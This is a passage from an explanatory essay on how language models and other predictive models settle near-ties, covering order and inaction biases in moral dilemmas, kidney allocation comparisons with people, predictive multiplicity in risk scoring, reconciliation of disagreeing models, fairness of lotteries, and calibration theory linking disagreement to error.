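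The features differed between models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no", out of a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards "yes" or "no", so a simpler test would have shown no bias. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever way the question was asked. That pull persisted at every level of reasoning, although it was sometimes as low as 0.16. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small pulls of any kind.

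The same models had fairly stable stances when Huang measured them in other ways. In one test they rated each course of action on numerical scales, and in another they stated a decision in their own words, which a second model classified. The two measures agreed well (median correlation 0.87), so a model can have a consistent leaning on a dilemma that a single yes-or-no question doesn't reveal.

Results from smaller models give less reason to think that reasoning reduces position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices. When told to explain their reasoning first, three of the models showed a much stronger position bias, and the fourth showed a stronger bias in the opposite direction. The explanations may have justified choices that the order of the options had already determined.

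### Choosing who gets a kidney

The studies so far mostly compare a model with itself. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people. One experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants, and each model answered the series 60 times. Across the pairs, 17% of people's choices went against the human majority. Each model went against its own majority less often, from 0.2% of choices for Llama 3.3 70B to 6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

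A crowd isn't quite comparable with one model, because each person in it might give the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that in practice people would consult one system repeatedly, so the spread of its answers is what matters. That is a fair reason to worry that a model hides disagreement, but it doesn't show that any one person is less decisive than the model.

The coin experiment is better evidence on that point. It let people and models answer "flip a coin" instead of naming a patient. People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the cases, whereas the models chose it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid naming a patient, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Most models still rarely used them.

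Refusing to flip a coin is reasonable for a model with a firm preference, but some of these models' preferences were not firm. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 cases when the two descriptions swapped places. GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each changed theirs in one case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. In another experiment, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between young heavy drinkers and old light drinkers, with no memory of earlier cases. Both models chose whoever was called Patient A, so their choices depended on the listing order and were not random.

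In the study, when two patients differed by one drink a day, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at temperature 1 and the heavier drinker in every run at temperatures 0 and 2. Several other models did the same. These results are hard to believe, because changing the temperature can't reverse which of two options is more probable. The prompts or labels probably differed between the runs.

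Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs in which one patient had the better claim on every count. Over 90% of people typically agreed on these, and the models agreed with them. On contested pairs, most models often favoured the patient whom most people did not. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained, and less to waiting time. If the same pattern held for Ruth and Omar, models would lean towards Ruth and people towards Omar because of a systematic difference in values, not because the models chose at random.

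Training can make models hesitate more often, but not necessarily in the cases where people hesitate. The researchers finetuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. None of the models chose the coin before this training, but they often did afterwards. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since it can be hard to predict when a person will hesitate. A simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted the decisions about as well as the best of the four models.

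### Inaction and irrelevant details

Besides the order of the options, the outcome of doing nothing can also affect a model's choice in a dilemma. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied that outcome. In one scenario, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

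To find hard cases, Lee and colleagues had a language model play five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian, who judges by consequences, and a deontologist, who judges by duties. They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least two of these characters consistently supported opposite outcomes. They then gave eight models both versions of each scenario without asking them to play a character.

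| Model | Same outcome both times | "No" both times | "Yes" both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 6% | 23% |

Gemma 3 12B supported the same outcome less often than random answers would have, but its answers were far from random, since its inconsistent ones nearly always favoured inaction. The larger model in each family was more consistent. On average, the eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of the selected scenarios and 12% of those that had failed the selection. The bias towards inaction was therefore stronger where moral theories, as portrayed by a language model, conflict.

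Some people would object to calling this a bias. On many moral views, killing is worse than letting die, and someone could believe that the deer's fate is the friend's business in both versions. Answering "no" to both would then be consistent. The objection is weaker when a model advises against both arranging an operation and cancelling it once somebody has booked it, because the patient's medical interests are the same in both cases.

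Using a plainly irrelevant detail avoids this dispute. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories and images before unrelated moral questions. The 30 stories and 30 images had a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options, so position can't explain the results.

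Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to follow a moral rule. Llama 3.2 3B showed the largest drop, more than 30 percentage points, even on easy questions such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The extra text, rather than its mood, may have caused much of this drop, because pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the model's score. When unpleasant stories are compared with neutral ones, the largest drop for any model on the easy questions was somewhat over 10 points.

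Three of the four main models were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the large one, was steadier. The stories had no statistically significant effect on its judgements of everyday actions, though unpleasant stories made it follow rules slightly less often on the easy questions. The result may not extend to current leading models.

### Near-ties outside ethics

Near-ties with no moral content make it easier to see whether a model settles on one answer. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI models of the time on number sequences that fit more than one rule. After 7, 11, 15, for example, the next number is 19 under one rule on the paper's list and 15 under another. The models had to give the next number and, in a separate conversation, the rule.

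The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. If each model had drawn evenly from the valid answers, the figures would have been between 8.5% and 15%. Telling the models to choose randomly among the possible rules made little difference. The researchers could see probabilities only for text-davinci-003, which tended to give the same answer even though it nearly always ranked the other valid continuations above invalid ones.

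Language models often face another kind of near-tie when they grade other models' work. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. Most pairs produced almost no variation, but more than a quarter had over 20% of verdicts differ from the majority, and one reached 56%. When the judges scored the same answers separately, both answers averaged over 9 out of 10, so many of the pairs had almost no difference in quality to judge.

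Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 72% of the pairs. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 59%, which chance could explain. These figures are hard to interpret because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials but treats "response A" as the one shown first when reporting the results. The 72% might reflect a preference for a position or for whichever answers were labelled A.

The order of two options can affect a model's verdict even when the model has found a good reason for it. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes models that had to tell an original research proposal from a version with a deliberately inserted flaw. They often chose the original in one order but not in the other. In 92% of such cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw when it chose correctly. Several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second. In these cases the order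 seems to have affected whether the model noticed a real difference, rather than how it broke a tie.

The order of options can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a social bias test that included "unknown" as an option. Reordering the options switched the model between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of the questions. The overall abstention rate changed much less because many of the switches cancelled out.

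### Whether human inconsistency excuses the models

People are inconsistent in similar ways. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which people's moral judgements depended on the order or wording of the scenarios, but they consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier study by Cheung and others compared models with people directly and found a stronger bias towards inaction in models, though it used only 13 pairs of scenarios.

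Sensitivity to order does not prove that a model has no values. People are sensitive to order too, and few would conclude that they have no values. Huang's results also suggest that a model can have both a stable stance and a strong order effect.

But this is a poor reason to rely on a single answer. If a hundred hospitals used one model biased towards Patient A, they would all share that bias, whereas the differing biases of a hundred doctors partly cancel out. People who know about their own order effects also guard against them when the stakes are high, for instance by shuffling exam scripts before marking them.

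The effect is also easier to detect in a model than in a person, because a model in a fresh conversation won't remember the first version of the case. A hospital could describe Ruth first in one conversation and Omar first in another. If the recommendation changed, the staff would know that the model had given them no usable advice about which patient to choose.

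## When equally accurate models disagree about a case

Equally accurate models can disagree about a case because of accidents in their training. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will repay. If it trained the model again with a different random seed, or on a slightly different sample of the same loans, the new model might be just as accurate overall but reject some applicants whom the first one approved. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

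Two equally accurate models can disagree about many cases. If each is wrong about 10% of applicants, they might be wrong about the same people and agree on everyone, or wrong about different people and disagree on 20%. The accuracy figures are the same either way, and a rejected applicant sees only one model's decision.

### Measuring agreement about one person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training the same kind of model many times on random resamples of the training data. If $B_1$ of $B$ models approve a person and $B_0$ reject them, the person's self-consistency is the probability that two different models, picked at random, agree:

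$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of pairs that disagree. For somebody whom 60 of 100 models approve,

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2 \times 40 \times 60}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.515$$

An even split gives 0.495, so this person's result is close to a coin flip. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.82. The formula doesn't use the true outcome, so even perfect self-consistency doesn't mean the models are right.

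One of the datasets was COMPAS, a much-studied set of American records used to predict who will reoffend. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on it (a random forest is a set of decision trees that vote). About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one around 0.5. On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women.

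Cooper and colleagues then built an ensemble, a group of models that decides jointly, and had it abstain whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the ensemble to answer. On Old Adult, a single forest was wrong 17% of the time on average. The ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, while the error rate on the cases where it abstained was close to 40%. But it abstained on many cases, especially men's, and on COMPAS the same threshold would make it abstain on almost half of the people.

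To reduce abstentions, they also tried replacing each model with a majority vote of several models, then checking whether the votes agreed. This version abstained less often, and its error rate on Old Adult was 14%. However, voting can make a decision almost independent of the seed without adding any information about the applicant. If each vote pooled 101 independent models, about 98% of the votes would approve the applicant who had 60 approvals in 100, and her self-consistency would rise to 0.96.

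### Why a newer study found less disagreement

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much more agreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. They collected 78 such models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

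All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. The models weren't near-copies of each other, since the points they gave to each factor varied considerably. The two figures together show how concentrated the disagreement was. Among the remaining 30% or so, average agreement must have been about

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.70}{0.30} = 0.70$$

Most of these people were close to the threshold, where a few points change the result.

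Singh and Castillo also calculated the most that the models could have disagreed. If $r$ out of $K$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree about that person. The total over everyone is largest when the errors are spread evenly across people. For a large number of models with an average error rate of $L$, average agreement therefore can't fall below about $1 - 2L(1-L)$. Their basic scoring system was wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019, which gives a minimum of about 55%. Actual agreement was far higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people, just as language models often give the same wrong answers.

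Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, and nobody has separated their effects. Cooper and colleagues changed the training data from model to model. Singh and Castillo kept the data fixed and varied the search for a good model, so their results leave out variation due to whose records happen to be in the sample. Another possible reason, which Singh and Castillo suggest, is that fewer models qualified in their study because they required more than accuracy. Signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score, and error rates had to be similar across groups. Cooper and colleagues suspected that small datasets cause some of the variation in this field. A random forest can also follow the quirks of its training sample more closely than a short list of points can.

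The 91% may also be too optimistic, because the 78 models came from ten runs of a search program and were not a random sample of all the equally good ones. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not test whether some other acceptable model would reverse a particular inmate's result.

### Using a disagreement to improve a model

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that when two models that output probabilities disagree substantially, it is always possible, given enough data, to show that one of them is wrong. It is therefore worth checking for such an error before deciding how to break a tie between them.

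The people for whom the two models' probabilities differ by more than some margin $\epsilon$ can be split into two groups, according to which model's probability is higher. At least one group contains at least half of these people. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one model's average is more than $\epsilon/2$ from the true average. Anyone with loan records can count how many people in a large group repaid, even though nobody can observe one person's probability of repaying.

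Suppose the models disagree about 1,000 of 10,000 borrowers, and the first always gives the higher figure. It predicts on average that 60% of them will repay, the second predicts 40%, and 45% actually do. The first model is 15 points too high, so the bank subtracts 15 points from each of its predictions for this group. If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of the population and the correction is $\Delta$, the model's average squared error falls by exactly

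$$\mu\Delta^2 = 0.1 \times 0.15^2 = 0.00225$$

The bank can repeat this as long as the models disagree about many people. Every correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't go below zero, so the process must end. The bank has to check the models on records that neither was trained on.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the reconciliation procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for five datasets, including COMPAS. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for thousands, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But they counted two predictions as agreeing if they were within 20 percentage points of each other, so one model could still give a borrower a 41% chance of repaying while the other gave 59%.

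Even a much smaller gap can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. If a bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, predictions of 79% and 81% lead to opposite decisions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that two models can nearly agree about almost everyone's probability and still recommend different actions for a substantial part of the population. The paper proposes a version of the procedure that also corrects the models with respect to the decision being made.

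Roth and colleagues state that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or coin flips might have settled in advance which days would be wet. The rainfall records would look the same either way. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day have no disagreement to reconcile, even if a better forecaster could have known each day's weather.

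The result can also depend on the arbitrary order in which models are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues had more than two models, they reconciled them one after another. On one income dataset, the final model had a squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. An applicant has no more reason to accept a decision that depends on this order than one that depends on a random seed, although the bank could at least keep the order that gives the lower error.

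Correcting a model can also make it more complex. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to one type of model, such as short scoring systems, and that a corrected model may no longer belong to that type. A prison that wants staff to add up the points by hand may not accept the corrections.

Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the corrected models still disagree. The researchers can't tell him his true probability. They can promise only that few people are in his position, so an institution can afford to send these cases to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable prediction.

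### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

The case for saying that an institution wrongs people like Kasey can be set out as follows:

1. For some people, the decision depends on the training seed or on whose records happened to be in the training data.
2. Neither of these is a reason to treat those people one way and not the other.
3. An institution wrongs someone if it makes an important decision about them without such a reason.
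4. So the institution wrongs those people.

Cooper and colleagues' experiments support the first premise, at least for people for whom the models' predictions have low self-consistency. A bank might dispute the second by citing its model's accuracy as the reason for a rejection. But accuracy is only a reason to use some accurate model, and it applies equally to the one that would have approved the loan, so it doesn't explain why this applicant should be rejected.

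The third premise is the most doubtful. If an employer has one job and two equally good applicants, it may toss a coin, and the loser is unlucky but has no obvious complaint. Tossing a coin over a defendant would be different, because a court owes the defendant a judgement on the facts. Cooper and colleagues are concerned with cases like the court's when they say that arbitrary classifications threaten the legitimacy of automated decisions. The premise seems true of institutions that owe people reasons, but much less plausible for others.

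Creel and Hellman (2022) reply that an arbitrary rule wrongs people when it is applied everywhere, not merely because it is arbitrary. Suppose the applicant with 60 approvals in 100 applies to ten banks. If each bank has trained its own model independently, the chance that all ten reject her and she gets no loan is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten use the same model, that chance is 40%, even though she can expect four rejections on average in both cases.

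In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) call this systemic exclusion. They cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies get hiring tools from the same supplier. They add that exclusion can build up over time, since someone who misses one opportunity may look like a weaker candidate for the next.

The reply is persuasive for loans and jobs, where people can usually try elsewhere, but less so when one decision settles almost everything. An inmate can't apply for parole in another prison system, so a single arbitrary refusal may harm him as much as ten would harm a borrower. Rejecting someone everywhere isn't always wrong either, since every airline should reject a pilot who can't see.

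### Four ways to settle a near-tie

The simplest option is for the institution to keep using the model it already has. This takes no extra work, two people with identical files get identical results, and no other model is known to be more accurate. But the same people lose every time the model is used. Singh and Castillo also point out that equally accurate models can differ in how evenly they treat different groups, so an institution that takes the first good model it finds may miss a fairer one.

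An institution could instead adopt a fixed rule for doubtful cases. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. They appeal to the legal principle of *favor rei*, that doubt should benefit the accused, and argue that the institution and not the inmate should bear the cost of uncertainty. Here is how the rule compared with their basic scoring system on the people released in 2019:

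| | Basic scoring system | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 43% | 28% |
| Missed, among those who did reoffend | 17% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% |

The gain in accuracy overstates the improvement. Since 71% of these people did not reoffend, flagging nobody would have been right just as often. The average of the accuracy on reoffenders and the accuracy on non-reoffenders is 70.0% for the basic system and 70.6% for the rule. The rule mainly exchanges one kind of error for another. That may well be right when the alternative is to keep someone in prison, but it has to be justified on moral grounds.

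The rule also depends on how many models the institution trains. Suppose 1% of all acceptable models would classify a certain inmate as low-risk. With ten models drawn at random, he has a 10% chance of benefiting, and with 78 his chance is 54%. The rule can't work for scarce goods, because a hospital with one kidney can't give the benefit of the doubt to both Ruth and Omar.

Passing the case to a person makes sense if that person can find out more, for instance by interviewing the applicant or ordering another test. Cooper and colleagues suggest using some process other than machine learning for the cases on which their ensemble abstains. When the person has only the same file, the argument for this is weaker. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions about similar ones. They also note that social biases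 concentrate the bad outcomes of this inconsistency on marginalized groups. A human decision is often easier to challenge, though, since the applicant can ask for an explanation. Human review is also expensive, so a panel of experts might manage 1% of cases but probably not the half of COMPAS cases that would fall below the threshold.

The remaining option is an open lottery, which Jain and colleagues defend for scarce goods. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving each an equal chance partly satisfies both claims. Broome adds that it would be strange if a patient with a slightly weaker claim had no chance. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better odds. If claims depended only on the chance of survival,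 patients with chances of 51% and 49% would have almost the same odds of getting the kidney.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, the second would win one time in a hundred. Jain and colleagues accept the point and limit the lottery to people near the cutoff. For example, if 400 people applied for 100 places on a training course, the 50 strongest would get places outright and the next 100 would draw for the other 50.

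Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to pick people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people in the top quarter of predictions was correct for 63.3% of them, and the partial lottery lowered this by only about 0.8 points. In another version, based on predictive multiplicity, they trained 11 models on different samples and gave places to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. A lottery filled the remaining places, with each person's odds based on how many models had ranked them there. With random forests, this version allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The losses were presumably small because the predictions near the cutoff contained little information.

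Lotteries can also reduce systemic exclusion, provided each institution draws separately. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, lotteries that lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2% left over 20% fewer people rejected by every decision-maker.

Jain and colleagues don't want lotteries in criminal justice, because defendants don't compete with each other for a limited number of acquittals. Singh and Castillo add that the people affected often dislike randomisation. A lottery, like picking, is also premature while a blood test could still show which of two patients would benefit from the kidney.

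## What calibration says about randomness, and what it leaves open

If 60 of 100 equally accurate models approve a loan applicant, this justifies giving her a 60% chance of repaying only if about 60% of all applicants with the same share of votes repay. When vote shares match repayment rates in this way, they are calibrated, and two models disagree with each other exactly as often as a single model is wrong.

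### Two kinds of calibration

Calibration can concern only the model's top answer or all of its probabilities. A model is top-answer calibrated if, for every confidence level $q$, its most probable answer $\hat y$ is right in a share $q$ of the cases where it has that confidence:

$$\Pr(Y = \hat y \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Full-distribution calibration is stricter. If a model gives many cases the same list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each option $k$ must be correct in a fraction $p_k$ of them.

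Suppose a model gives A 60%, B 40% and C 0% on each of a large set of questions, and A is correct on 60% of them. The model is top-answer calibrated, whichever answer is correct on the rest. But if C is correct on the other 40%, the model's probabilities for B and C are badly wrong.

The usual measure of top-answer calibration is expected calibration error. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, give the standard formula. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

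$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 500 | 92% | 84% | 8 points |

The expected calibration error is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 8$ points.

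A low measured calibration error can hide large miscalibration, because underconfidence and overconfidence in the same bin cancel out. For example, a bin might contain 100 answers given with 82% confidence, all of them right, and 100 given with 98% confidence, of which only 80 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 90%, so the measured gap is zero, even though the more confident answers are less reliable.

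### Why calibrated models disagree as often as they err

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved the link between calibration and disagreement in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They consider an ensemble of networks that differ only because of randomness in training, such as the random seed. Each network gives a single answer, and the ensemble's probability for option $k$ is the share $p_k$ of networks that answer $k$.

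Take all the cases with the same vote shares. Two networks picked at random both name $k$ with probability $p_k^2$, so they disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

On each of these cases, a single network predicts $k$ with probability $p_k$. If the ensemble is fully calibrated, $k$ is correct in a share $p_k$ of them. The network therefore predicts $k$ and is right with probability $p_k \times p_k$, so its error rate is again $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. In effect, the correct answer is distributed like the answer of one more network. Averaging over all the vote shares extends the result to the whole dataset.

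The table works this out for two options, and adds the error rate of a system that always takes the more popular answer.

| Vote split | Two networks disagree | One network errs | The more popular answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 48% | 48% | 40% |
| 75/25 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90/10 | 18% | 18% | 10% |

The equality holds on average, not case by case. If networks split 90/10 on each of ten cases, the popular answer is typically right in nine and wrong in one. A randomly chosen network errs 10% of the time on each of the nine and 90% on the tenth, which averages to 18%. Disagreement is 18% on every case, so it can't be used to identify the one where the popular answer is wrong.

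Jiang and colleagues point out that the proof also covers a single calibrated network if the system draws each answer at random from the network's probabilities. Two draws then disagree as often as one draw is wrong. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof along these lines. They show that the disagreement rate equals the error rate predicted by the model's own probabilities, so the theorem means that a calibrated model predicts its own error rate correctly.

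Calibrated uncertainty therefore makes decisions random only if the system samples. A model with calibrated probabilities of 90% and 10% gives the same answer every time if it always takes the more probable option, and it errs in 10% of such cases. If it samples, its answers vary and it errs in 18%. For two options with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, where $q$ is the larger, sampling adds

$$2q(1-q) - (1-q) = (1-q)(2q-1)$$

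to the error rate. This is zero at an even split and largest at 75/25, where it is 12.5 points. A calibrated model loses no accuracy by sampling on an exact tie, but it does lose accuracy whenever it has some reason to prefer one answer.

With an ensemble, the variation comes from training, and calibration doesn't remove that arbitrariness. It only lets the bank predict that, among applicants with a 60/40 vote, any single network will be wrong about 48% of the time and a majority vote about 40% of the time.

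Top-answer calibration isn't enough for the theorem. In the example where C is correct whenever A isn't, two samples disagree $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 48\%$ of the time. But a sample is right only when it is A and A is correct, which happens $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time, so the error rate is 64%.

The theorem also gives a reference point for error-incoherence, the share of squared error that comes from variation between runs. When each run names one option, the variance equals the disagreement rate, and the total squared error is twice the rate of wrong answers because each wrong answer scores 2. If the answer shares are fully calibrated, the disagreement rate equals the rate of wrong answers, so error-incoherence across the whole set of questions is exactly 50%. A lower value means that two runs agree more often than one run is right, so anyone who treated consistency as confidence would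 be overconfident.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) compared bias and variance image by image, using the networks' probabilities instead of their final answers. Squared bias and variance were roughly equal on images that the networks classified correctly, but squared bias was usually larger on misclassified images. The pattern was much clearer in large networks than in small ones.

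### Whether real networks fit the theorem

Without calibration, two networks that each misclassify 34% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of them. Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of four ways on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between the networks | Average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
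| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The disagreement and error rates are close in every row, though networks trained on the same images disagree somewhat less often than they make errors. Results were similar on a dataset with 100 classes, and when the researchers trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, which raised the error rate to 50% or more. Calibration error was two to three times larger for the networks that shared their training images, as the theory would suggest.

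Surprisingly, a single pair of networks usually gives a good estimate of the error rate. The theorem concerns the average over many pairs, and an ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated because its vote shares can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Jiang and colleagues leave open why individual pairs stay so close to the average.

Disagreement is useful in practice because it can be measured without knowing the right answers. A hospital with a new scanner could train two networks, run both on the new scans and use their disagreement rate as an estimate of their error rate. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three combinations of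 training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular. The theorem guarantees the match only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Checking that requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may be possible to assume calibration on data like the training data.

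Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration holds where it is most needed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds photographs of the same ten classes from another source. Calibration worsened on all three of their measures as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even on CIFAR-10. It was worse overall on CINIC-10.

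Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as calibration error grew, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can evidently remain a useful warning when the theorem no longer guarantees anything, and these researchers' measure of calibration doesn't explain why.

Low disagreement is much weaker evidence, because networks can make the same mistake. Suppose two skin classifiers both default to "benign" for every photograph from an unfamiliar camera, and 30% of the lesions in those photographs are malignant. The classifiers never disagree on them, but both are wrong 30% of the time.

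### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Calibration doesn't require knowledge. Someone who answers "50%" to every question in a set where half the correct answers are yes is perfectly calibrated and might not have read the questions. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain on odd days and dry on even days. They compare forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for dry). It is the sum of two parts:

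$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}$$

We calculate them by putting all the days with the same forecast in one bin. The calibration score is the average squared distance between the forecast and the frequency of rain in its bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather inside the bins, which is low when a forecaster has sorted similar days together. The formula holds because the average squared distance of a set of values from any number equals their variance plus the squared distance between that number and their mean. The table gives the long-run values of all three scores, and lower is better for each.

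| Forecast for odd and even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is the only one who isn't calibrated, but is far more useful than the one who always says 50%. Somebody planning a picnic could learn to read "25%" as "dry", whereas a constant 50% wouldn't help them tell dry days from wet ones. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

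The two calibrated forecasters also disagree by 50 percentage points every day. However, two calibrated forecasters can't be on opposite sides of 50% in every case. If one gave more than 50% exactly on the days when the other gave less, rain would have to fall on more than half of those days for the first to be calibrated, and on fewer than half for the second.

They can still lean opposite ways on many cases. Suppose a disease has two markers, and 1,000 patients divide as follows:

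| Markers | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 300 | 300 |
| Only the red marker | 200 | 100 |
| Only the blue marker | 200 | 100 |
| Neither | 300 | 0 |

One clinic tests only for a red marker. Of the 500 patients who have it, 400 are ill, and of the 500 who lack it, 100 are, so the clinic gives risks of 80% and 20% and is perfectly calibrated. Another clinic tests only for a blue marker, which has the same illness rates, so it is perfectly calibrated too. But for the 400 patients with exactly one marker, one clinic gives a risk of 80% and the other gives 20%. If both clinics treat anyone they give a risk above 50%, whether these patients get treatment depends on which clinic they visit, and neither clinic could discover this by checking its own calibration.

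### Becoming calibrated by flipping coins

A forecaster can deliberately achieve calibration without learning anything about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to be calibrated and an opponent, Nature, tries to prevent it.

A forecaster who isn't allowed to randomise can be made badly miscalibrated. Suppose an adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Then it always rains on days with a forecast of 30% and never rains on days with a forecast of 60%, and every forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it is given.

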